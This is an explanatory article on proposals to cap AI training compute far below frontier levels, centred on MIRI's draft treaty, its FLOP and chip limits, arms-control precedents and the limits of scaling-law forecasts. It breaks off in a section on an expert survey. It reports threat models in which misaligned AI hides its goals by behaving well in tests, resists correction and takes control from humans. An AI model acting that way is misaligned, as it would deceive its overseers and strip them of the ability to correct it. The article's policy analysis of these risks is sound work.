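# Unknown danger thresholds and the case for capping AI training far below the frontier

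## What is the argument for a low limit on AI training?

Some researchers argue that governments should forbid AI training above a certain scale, and that the limit should be far below the scale of the most capable existing systems. They argue this because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could take control from humans, and if someone builds a system past that point, there may be no second chance. Most of the detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has studied the risks of advanced AI for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the institute's Technical Governance Team, presents the case most fully.

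### Training and its scale

A modern AI model consists of numbers called parameters, hundreds of billions of them or, in the biggest models, trillions. A training run sets them by feeding the model data and adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that the model's output improves on some measure. Developers begin with pre-training, usually the largest run, in which a language model learns general patterns by predicting what comes next across an enormous collection of text. Any later training is called post-training, and it can teach the model to follow instructions or to work through a hard problem at length. Running the finished model is called inference, which also takes computing power but ordinarily leaves the parameters unchanged.

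Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. They count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. NVIDIA's H100, a chip that many developers use for training, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 670 years to train GPT-4. Developers spread the work over many thousands of chips and finish in months.

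The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, or about 24 times the figure for GPT-4. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a public question about when anyone would pass 10^27, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Larger runs have probably taken place without a published estimate, because developers often keep these figures secret and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

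Estimates of training compute are also rough. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's test scores. When its staff tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. More compute also doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute on the final training run of GPT-5 than on that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found gains in post-training. Compute is a loose guide to what a model can do, which is a problem for regulation based on it.

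### The limit and the danger

In this debate, "threshold" can mean either the danger threshold or a cap. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which an AI system could take lasting control from humans. Like the load at which a bridge collapses, it exists whether or not anyone has worked it out. A cap is a legal limit on training that people choose and can amend.

A training cap limits the number of operations, but the danger threshold is a level of ability. MIRI explains why it accepts this mismatch in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a commentary on its own draft treaty. Ideally, the law would limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, "and by then it might be too late". They can estimate its compute before training, and outsiders can check the estimate by monitoring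 the chips.

Proponents fear that crossing the danger threshold could lead to takeover, the permanent loss of human control to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Discussions of takeover usually centre on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues start from a similar definition, but Article II of their draft defines ASI as any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system with gaps in its skills might meet the second definition but not the first. So the danger threshold may lie below ASI in the ordinary sense, and a cap meant only to prevent ASI in that sense could be too high.

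Proponents of a cap fear misaligned systems, whose training has left them with goals that their developers did not intend. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, so developers cannot write in the goal they want or reliably check which one the model has. Scher and colleagues also list misuse, war, mass unemployment and surveillance among the risks of advanced AI, but they think humanity could probably survive those. Proponents disagree about how likely takeover by misaligned systems is. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments take no aggressive action soon. Scher and colleagues rest their case on a much lower number, arguing that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. A reader who thinks MIRI's estimate is far too high could therefore still find the case for a cap worth examining.

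### The argument in steps

Scher and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a list, and parts of it sit in different places in their paper and in MIRI's other writings. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can locate the danger threshold in advance.
2. Once a system has crossed it, humans cannot undo the crossing.
3. Developers and governments may not notice the approach to it in time.
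4. Stopping early costs less than stopping late.
5. So the cap must sit well below any plausible danger threshold.

In reply to the question "Why not wait and pause later?", Scher and colleagues write that the field "lacks reliable methods to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities". Governments should therefore "set conservative limits on AI development, rather than risk overshooting catastrophic thresholds". Article I of the draft treaty would write this into law by requiring each party to refrain from activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because of "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". The commentary adds that the treaty has to stop people from making ASI by accident. Scher and colleagues contrast this with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans their use and transfer but does not try to stop anyone from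 testing one or making one by mistake.

Because the threshold is unknown, it could be one model generation away or twenty. MIRI itself believes that today's most capable models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

Not knowing where the danger threshold lies is a reason to stop because crossing it could be irreversible. Engineers normally learn from failure, and AI developers constantly release models, see what goes wrong and correct it. MIRI argues that this method fails at the danger threshold, because a system able to take control could also resist correction, so developers must get it right on the "first critical try". Scher and colleagues show how strict this standard is by comparing their proposed treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty and acquired nuclear weapons anyway, and North Korea signed it and later left.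 Historians of arms control still generally count it a success, since there might have been many more nuclear states without it. On this view, a ban on ASI would fail with even one such exception.

People might not know where the danger threshold is and still notice when they are getting close to it, so the argument also needs the claim that they might not notice. One reason they might not is that developers discover a model's abilities only after the model exists. Another is that progress could be fast. Scher and colleagues think that if AI systems become able to do AI research themselves, the step from there to substantially superhuman systems might take only months or a few years. MIRI also holds that good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety, since a capable system with the wrong goals would have every reason to behave well until it had a real chance of taking control.

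The argument for acting early is partly that a limit would be harder to enforce later. At present an authority would mainly have to watch large training runs, which need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. If a model already existed that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, the authority would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more intrusive. A model that could largely automate AI development would also make enforcement harder, because it could find more efficient training methods and so make up for a shortage of chips. Even without such models, delay would make enforcement harder as chips spread to more places. Governments that come to see the strategic value of AI may also build large secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not exist yet. MIRI adds that economies will come to depend on AI services, making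 them harder to shut down every year.

These points support the view that an early stop is easier to enforce, but stopping early also means giving up more of AI's potential benefits. An early stop is better overall only if easier enforcement and a lower chance of AI takeover together outweigh those lost benefits. Proponents think the chance of takeover almost settles the question by itself. Someone who puts that chance at one in a million and values the benefits highly could accept every point about enforcement and still prefer to stop later.

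The argument calls for a cap well below the danger threshold, partly because nobody knows where the threshold is, and a cap meant to sit just under it could turn out to be above it. The margin also allows for algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI cites an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold a year, so a cap agreed today would permit more capable models by the time it came into force.

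MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. The institute calls even this limit a gamble that nobody could train an ASI within it using the methods available when the treaty began. Lowering the cap improves the odds, but any choice of limit still involves guesswork about whether it is safe.

### The fog and the cliff

MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog, knowing that there is a cliff somewhere ahead but having almost no idea how far away it is. The correct decision, MIRI writes, is to "slam on the brakes". The cliff and the fog would each be much less alarming alone. The driver could creep through fog toward a shallow ditch and accept the risk of getting stuck, and in clear air she could drive up to the cliff and park.

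In fog, most people slow down until they can stop within the distance they can see. The main alternative to a low cap is a conditional policy that works similarly. Developers keep training more capable models and test each one for stated warning signs. When a sign appears, they must add safeguards or stop.

Supporters of such a policy can accept that nobody knows where the danger threshold lies and that crossing it would be irreversible, but they think people would notice they were getting close in time to stop. MIRI thinks there would be almost no warning and that stopping would take a long time, since it doubts that even clear evidence of danger would bring governments to halt development everywhere.

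In some ways the comparison with a driver makes stopping AI training look easier than it is. A driver who stops loses a few minutes, whereas Scher and colleagues say that their halt might last decades. The driver also decides alone, while a government that stops its own developers has to worry about others who continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Most importantly, the driver knows that the cliff exists. People who doubt that AI systems would ever try to take control will find no reason to stop in the comparison.

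### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

The argument reached a wide audience in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had just published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on training compute, which governments would lower as algorithms improved. He gave no number for the ceiling. He already argued, among other things, that nobody could work out beforehand what would happen at which level, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without realising it.

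MIRI restated the point in *The Problem*, published on its website in February 2025. It wrote that a policy of "wait and see" was "probably not survivable", given the pace of progress and the difficulty of predicting the point of no return. Its most urgent request at the time was for an "off switch", the legal and technical means for governments to shut down frontier projects or impose a general ban when they decided to. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at book length that September in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

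The draft treaty followed in November 2025 and added details the *TIME* article had left open, including numerical limits and ways to verify them. Yudkowsky had relied on lowering the ceiling over time to offset algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research that produces better algorithms, and let the treaty's technical body lower the limits if that proved insufficient. They do not expect governments to adopt any of this soon. In MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, the United States and China begin with much smaller steps, such as tracking chips and notifying each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits on training that each side can verify.

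## What limits have been proposed, and how far below today's systems do they sit?

The draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP depends on several other numbers in the draft, including one measured in chips rather than operations. Other researchers have also proposed caps, not all of them with figures. Most of the figures can be converted into FLOP and compared with the largest published estimate for a training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

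### The numbers in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets limits by the size of the training run. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling an authority. From 10^22 to 10^24, a government must declare the run beforehand and the developer must wait for approval. Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the run has an exemption. The draft defines training as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so a developer could not escape the limits by calling a run fine-tuning or an experiment. Chips do more operations a second at lower precision, and a developer might try to count two low-precision operations as one. To prevent this, the draft uses either the count in 16-bit equivalents or the raw count, whichever is higher.

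For a training run in the middle band, the report to the treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, must include the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the site, and either side may refuse or ask for changes. The code may use only methods on a list that the agency keeps. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Models trained in this band would also help the agency see whether methods were still improving in spite of the treaty.

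These rules would reach quite small projects. MIRI estimates that a run at the 10^24 cap would cost around a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the size, would cost roughly ten thousand. A university group doing a run that small would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the agency had exempted its kind of work. Scher and colleagues say models of this scale have appeared harmless so far, but they want an authority to monitor them because better methods could make them dangerous.

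A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to restrict further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they had published the parameters of many of these for anyone to copy. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using such models, but Scher and colleagues think they could prevent heavy modification. The draft therefore treats all further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. The limit also covers the post-training of new models.

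Owners could keep running their existing models on monitored chips, including models trained far above the cap. The most capable general-purpose models would therefore be the old ones until someone found a way to train better ones within the cap.

The agency could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General deems safe. An exempt run might be allowed to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or be approved by default in the middle band.

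The numbers are open to revision, and MIRI says it isn't tied to them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), an earlier version of the treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same FLOP limits. Its council would have fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could make a change permanent by simple majority.

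The choice of council matters because Scher and colleagues count on the agency to lower the limits if training methods keep improving. Under the two-member council, either government could let an emergency reduction expire by withholding its consent. A majority vote would remove that obstacle, but a great power might refuse to join a treaty whose limits others could tighten against its will. The later draft seems more realistic about what Washington and Beijing would sign, but its cap may be hard to lower quickly.

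### Sixteen chips

A limit on FLOP is of little use unless inspectors can detect training runs, so the draft treaty also regulates hardware. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Chips count as one set if they share a site, if fast connections link them (above 25 gigabits a second between machines), or if their owner networks them to work on one job.

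The number 16 comes partly from a calculation about time. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and about twice as many 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses the 8-bit format and keeps the chips busy half the time, which they call realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel, and 16 chips then deliver about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. Dividing the limits by this rate gives:

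- 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins: about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit: 73 days
- 10^24 FLOP, the cap on training: 730 days, or two years

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the bottom of the licensed band in a week, but would need two years to reach the cap. MIRI points out that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that the authorities might detect it. The rule on chips gives much weaker protection to the post-training limit, which covers changes to existing models. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could download a powerful model and pass that limit in about ten weeks.

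Detection gets harder as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a facility with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would allow too much training, because 1,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 cap in less than twelve days.

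*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had suggested an even lower limit. A footnote to the *Tentative Draft* says that 16 chips is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe, which puts the book's limit at eight. Eight H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. As in the treaty, owners of larger clusters could keep using them if they accepted monitoring. The book's website justifies the low number on the grounds that a limit that is too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, who would have to spend at least $270,000 on nine H100s anyway, whereas a limit that is too high kills everyone. It adds that humanity shouldn't try to work out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

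### Caps that fall, and caps on other things

In his 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling to fall as algorithms improved. How fast it would have to fall depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of that reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

Suppose governments cap training at 10^24 FLOP and lower the cap over time to keep out the same capabilities. The cap would have to drop to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years if the compute needed for those capabilities falls threefold each year, or in just over one year if it falls sixtyfold. Sixteen unmonitored chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, so inspectors would then have to start looking for still smaller clusters. Barnett thinks regulation by compute would probably become infeasible if this went on without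 limit, for example until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A falling cap therefore works for a few years at most unless something slows the efficiency gains, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research.

Barnett co-wrote the draft treaty with three others, and his paper describes a very similar regime in which the cap has no fixed value. He asks for less, however, arguing only that governments which see no need for a cap today should keep the ability to impose one, chiefly by tracking AI chips and limiting their spread.

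The idea of a treaty cap predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023), co-written by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI above a "Moratorium Threshold" of compute. It borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would set hard limits on the compute for both training and running models. His aim in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), is to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects would absorb power from the people who built it. MIRI's draft does not cap the compute used to run existing models and relies on monitoring the chips.

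Two proposals from 2026 would freeze development near its present level. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Semafor reported that the pause is meant to give the industry time to build what it needs for safe development.

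The other, from an interdisciplinary group, is a "hardwired pause". Three of the group's members, professors of economics, statistics and philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised the plan in the Indian newspaper Mint in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They could still make chips that are good only for inference, such as those with one approved model's architecture and parameters built into the circuits. As these came into use, owners would phase out the older chips, and the means of training a new frontier model would gradually disappear. Such chips already exist, but buyers have little reason to choose them while a better model arrives every few months, a drawback that a pause would remove. The professors also suggest internationally governed research sites that could keep some training chips for declared work.

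The Berkeley group's pause is much looser than MIRI's cap in one respect. The professors accept that training a small model on one computer may be undetectable. They are concerned with runs that are significantly larger than those behind current frontier models and would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. MIRI similarly estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about two months for a run the size of Grok 4's. So the pause would do little at first about a run of 10^25 FLOP on older chips, which is ten times MIRI's cap, but it would become stricter as those chips wore out.

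The plans also conflict over chip design. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient AI chips, while the Berkeley plan relies on manufacturers producing many fast new inference chips. Scher and colleagues considered a halt to chip production, which would give other countries more time to respond to a breakout. They decided this wasn't clearly worth losing the use of the chips, since they think inspectors could track the chips and check what they were doing. Inference-only chips weaken this objection, because much of the economic value would survive. The Berkeley plan acknowledges that, as with MIRI's plan, someone first has to count the training chips already in the world. It also warns that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists. It argues only that a pause is feasible and could last a decade or more, and leaves policymakers to decide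 whether to have one.

### Bans and reporting duties

The table lists the proposed numerical limits, with two legal reporting thresholds and some models for comparison. For limits on chips, it shows how many operations the chips could perform in a year of training at the rate calculated above.

| Limit or model | FLOP | Share of 5 × 10^26 | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025), estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 1 | |
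| Reporting line in US rules | 10^26 | 1/5 | Developer has safety and reporting duties |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimate | 2 × 10^25 | 1/25 | |
| Reporting line in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 1/50 | Developer has safety and reporting duties |
| DeepSeek-V3, estimate | 3 × 10^24 | about 1/170 | |
| Draft treaty, cap on training | 10^24 | 1/500 | Ban |
| Draft treaty, 16 unmonitored chips | 5 × 10^23 a year | 1/1,000 | Chips must go to a monitored facility |
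| Yudkowsky and Soares, eight chips | 2.5 × 10^23 a year | 1/2,000 | Owner must accept monitoring |
| Draft treaty, cap on post-training | 10^23 | 1/5,000 | Ban |
| Draft treaty, start of licensed band | 10^22 | 1/50,000 | Developer needs approval |

The two reporting thresholds are higher than the proposed caps, and they trigger duties for developers instead of banning training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and may then sell the model. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California adopted the same figure in a law that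 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would sort developers into tiers with different duties. Hashim reported in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that all of them would have to release transparency reports. xAI could lawfully train Grok 4 again under any of these rules.

Legislators can set a reporting threshold imprecisely without doing much harm. If it is too low, developers of some harmless models have to file paperwork, and if it is too high, legislators can lower it. A cap that is too low, however, prevents useful models from being built. The laws show that governments on both sides of the Atlantic already accept FLOP as a legal measure, which removes one possible objection to a cap, but they don't support any particular level for it.

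The fractions in the table probably understate the gap in compute, because the largest runs of 2026 have no published estimates, but they overstate the gap in ability. A model trained with a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute is worse than Grok 4, but far less than five hundred times worse. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, as near the state of the art in August 2025, though its developer used only about three times the compute that their proposed cap would allow.

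Another way to measure the gap is in years of algorithmic progress. If research were unrestricted and progress were threefold a year, it would take a little under six years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that needed 5 × 10^26 at the outset. At sixtyfold progress a year, it would take about eighteen months. MIRI imagined that the treaty would come into force one to two years after it published the draft. On the fastest estimate, which may well be too high, algorithmic progress might close the whole gap between the cap and Grok 4 before the treaty took effect, and negotiators would have to choose a smaller number to get the protection that MIRI had in mind. Because the estimates vary so widely, "500 times lower" is a poor guide to what kind of model a cap of 10^24 would permit on the day it began.

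### Precedents in arms control

Governments have agreed before to numerical limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues give two main examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warship tonnage and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, which it listed by name. Under START, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

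These treaties support part of the case for a low cap, because they show that rival powers can agree on a number, declare what they possess and allow others to check. START's inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. Scher and colleagues also value numerical limits because these prevent disputes about what vaguer language means.

The comparison is weaker on the size of the cut. START left each side with more than half of its deployed warheads, and the Washington treaty let the major naval powers keep large fleets. Neither required any party to cut to a five-hundredth of its former level. The parties also knew quite well what a battleship or a warhead could do, and they were trying to limit an expensive competition and keep a tolerable balance between them. They needed no margin for the possibility that one more weapon would prove uncontrollable. The Washington treaty lasted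 only until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave, while MIRI's halt might have to last for decades.

In another way, MIRI's draft asks for less than the naval treaty did, since nobody has to scrap an existing model. It limits an activity, so the closer precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries kept the larger weapons they had already built but found it harder to develop new ones. Scher and colleagues see a parallel, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable and so more hazardous models. They add that a cap on AI training would also make it less likely that someone crosses an unforeseen danger threshold by accident, a benefit the test ban didn't need to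 provide.

The history of test bans also contains a warning about limits that inspectors can't check. The nuclear powers that signed the first test ban in 1963 left out underground explosions because those were hard to detect, and even the 1974 treaty only capped their size. MIRI, by contrast, proposes a limit of 16 chips that it doubts anyone can monitor reliably, because it thinks a higher limit would be too dangerous.

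## Why can nobody say in advance which training run would be dangerous?

Developers usually forecast the result of a very large training run before starting it. They train a series of much smaller models, plot how the models improve as the runs get bigger, and extend the curve. This method works, but it doesn't show how large a run would produce a model able to take control from humans. If it did, governments could set the cap just below that size, and the case for a wide margin would be much weaker.

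### What scaling laws forecast

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers measure its error with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. Researchers average it over text the model did not see in training.

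Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. Some of the trends held while the quantities grew more than ten-million-fold. DeepMind researchers published a later version of the law in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

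L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain after unlimited training, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade off model size against the amount of data.

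DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those values and the best split of the budget, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above E. Going from MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 would remove about 60%.

Nobody has a settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law, which prompted the experiments in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Without an explanation, researchers can't be sure the curve continues beyond the largest run they have measured, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. But the power law has held over a very wide range so far, and a sudden break isn't the main worry.

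The bigger limitation is that each curve describes one set of methods and one kind of data. MIRI points out that developers are improving both quickly, so a curve fitted to this year's small models is a poor guide to what the field will produce with next year's methods. MIRI adds that solid forecasts might become possible during a halt, if the halt stopped improvements in algorithms and data. Those forecasts would reduce the uncertainty that justifies the cap.

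### From error to ability

A low cross-entropy loss is not dangerous in itself, so a forecaster must work out what a model with a given loss can do before saying anything about danger.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see whether scores improved predictably as the loss fell. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed low and then jumped. Jumps are the hardest pattern to forecast because small models' scores show no sign of them. Even the choice of text for measuring the loss could reverse the trend on a task.

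*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests that loss predicts ability more reliably when developers keep the mix of training data fixed. In its experiments, models with the same loss then had similar abilities, even when they differed in size or architecture. Each task has its own curve connecting loss to ability, and a developer who knows the curve can work out how much compute a given ability will take. However, the curves vary widely between tasks, and developers learn their shape by training models. For a level of loss that no model has reached, the scaling law predicts how much compute is needed to reach it but not what abilities the model will have.

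Other researchers predict test scores directly from compute, without using the loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of what they expected. At 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's cap, they put the boundary at 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

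This is good evidence that compute constrains ability, better than many critics of compute limits would expect. But in mathematics the boundary kept rising, so newer models did better with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues note that a new type of training method could raise the boundary elsewhere too. A regulator who wants to prevent a takeover can't ignore such exceptions, since one unexpected ability might be enough for one.

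Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Some methods used training compute and others used the model's release date. The best method used release date and was typically off by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the best method based on compute. The researchers suspect that release date works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Their approach can give a fair idea of how the best models will score next year. It is less useful for setting a cap, because a regulator needs to know what a run of a given size could produce, and that changes with training methods.

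### An estimate of how much compute is enough

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, try to link the loss to human-level work without using benchmarks. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the co-author of MIRI's draft treaty.) They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a human expert or a model wrote it. The loss above E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge, so the judge needs more text as the loss falls. A human judge needs more text than an ideal one, by some factor. If even a skilled judge would have to read more than the length of a scientific paper, the model can write papers that pass for real ones. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that such a model is at least as competent as the scientists it imitates.

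Barnett and Besiroglu's method turns a scaling law into an amount of compute, but the answer depends heavily on how long the text must be. Under the DeepMind values, making the text ten times longer takes about three million times more compute. In an internal poll about the length needed for AI to transform the economy, Epoch AI staff gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That range alone spreads the compute estimate over about 13 powers of ten. Barnett and Besiroglu call their choice of length extremely speculative and say that nobody has yet tested the method.

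Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined these estimates with trends in spending, chips and algorithms to forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median forecast was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Another set of default inputs, quoted in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, gave a median of 2036.

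Even a precise version of this estimate would give only an upper bound on the compute needed to match human experts. A government setting a cap needs a lower bound, an amount of compute that is certainly too little. The method estimates the compute needed to imitate experts perfectly, and other ways of matching them may need much less. As Barnett and Besiroglu point out, a program can play excellent Go without playing like a human. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, also described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

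Forecasters can guess at the threshold instead of bounding it. In an online discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a defender of the approach estimated that transformative AI would take about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. That is 200,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the uncertainty in the exponent follows a bell curve, there is still about a 4% chance that a run of Grok 4's size would have been enough in 2023. So someone could believe that the threshold is probably very far away and still be unable to rule out that it is close.

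### From ability to the power to take over

Even if someone could predict every ability of a model from its training compute, the danger threshold would still be hard to find, because a system's power to take control also depends on its circumstances.

How dangerous a model is may depend partly on how many copies of it are running. The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards, and processing a token in training takes about three times as many operations as generating one. If a developer trains a model on ten trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could in principle generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, enough for about 350,000 copies each writing ten tokens a second. Real systems run less efficiently, so the true number would be lower. But a model that could do little damage alone might do a lot with that many copies, and its owner could run more by buying chips,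 without any more training.

A model's performance also depends on the tools it is given. Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and instructions, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The best public setup using the same model, with no retraining, solved 62.2%. Someone who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

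A model's access to the world can vary as much as its tools. A model that only answers questions in a chat window has fewer ways to gain power than one that has passwords to a company's servers and can start other programs. Society's defences can also change. A given level of hacking skill is less dangerous once companies have fixed their software, and defenders may use AI to do that. So the danger threshold can move up as well as down, and a cap on training controls only one of the factors that determine whether a system is past it. A forecast made before training would have to predict how people will use the model for years afterwards.

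Advocates of a cap most fear AI that can do the work of an AI researcher, which could arrive before any system can take control by itself. Such an AI might quickly help to build one past the danger threshold. In late 2025, MIRI thought it plausible that AI could do frontier research on its own within a couple of years, and noted OpenAI's plan to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

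The automated researcher also undermines forecasts based on scaling laws, because those forecasts assume that methods stay the same, and the system's job would be to change them.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their best guess was around December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Matching experts on a few well-defined tasks is easier than running a research programme, so the date for an automated researcher is even more uncertain.

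### What experts think

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how such limits should work. The team, with members from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

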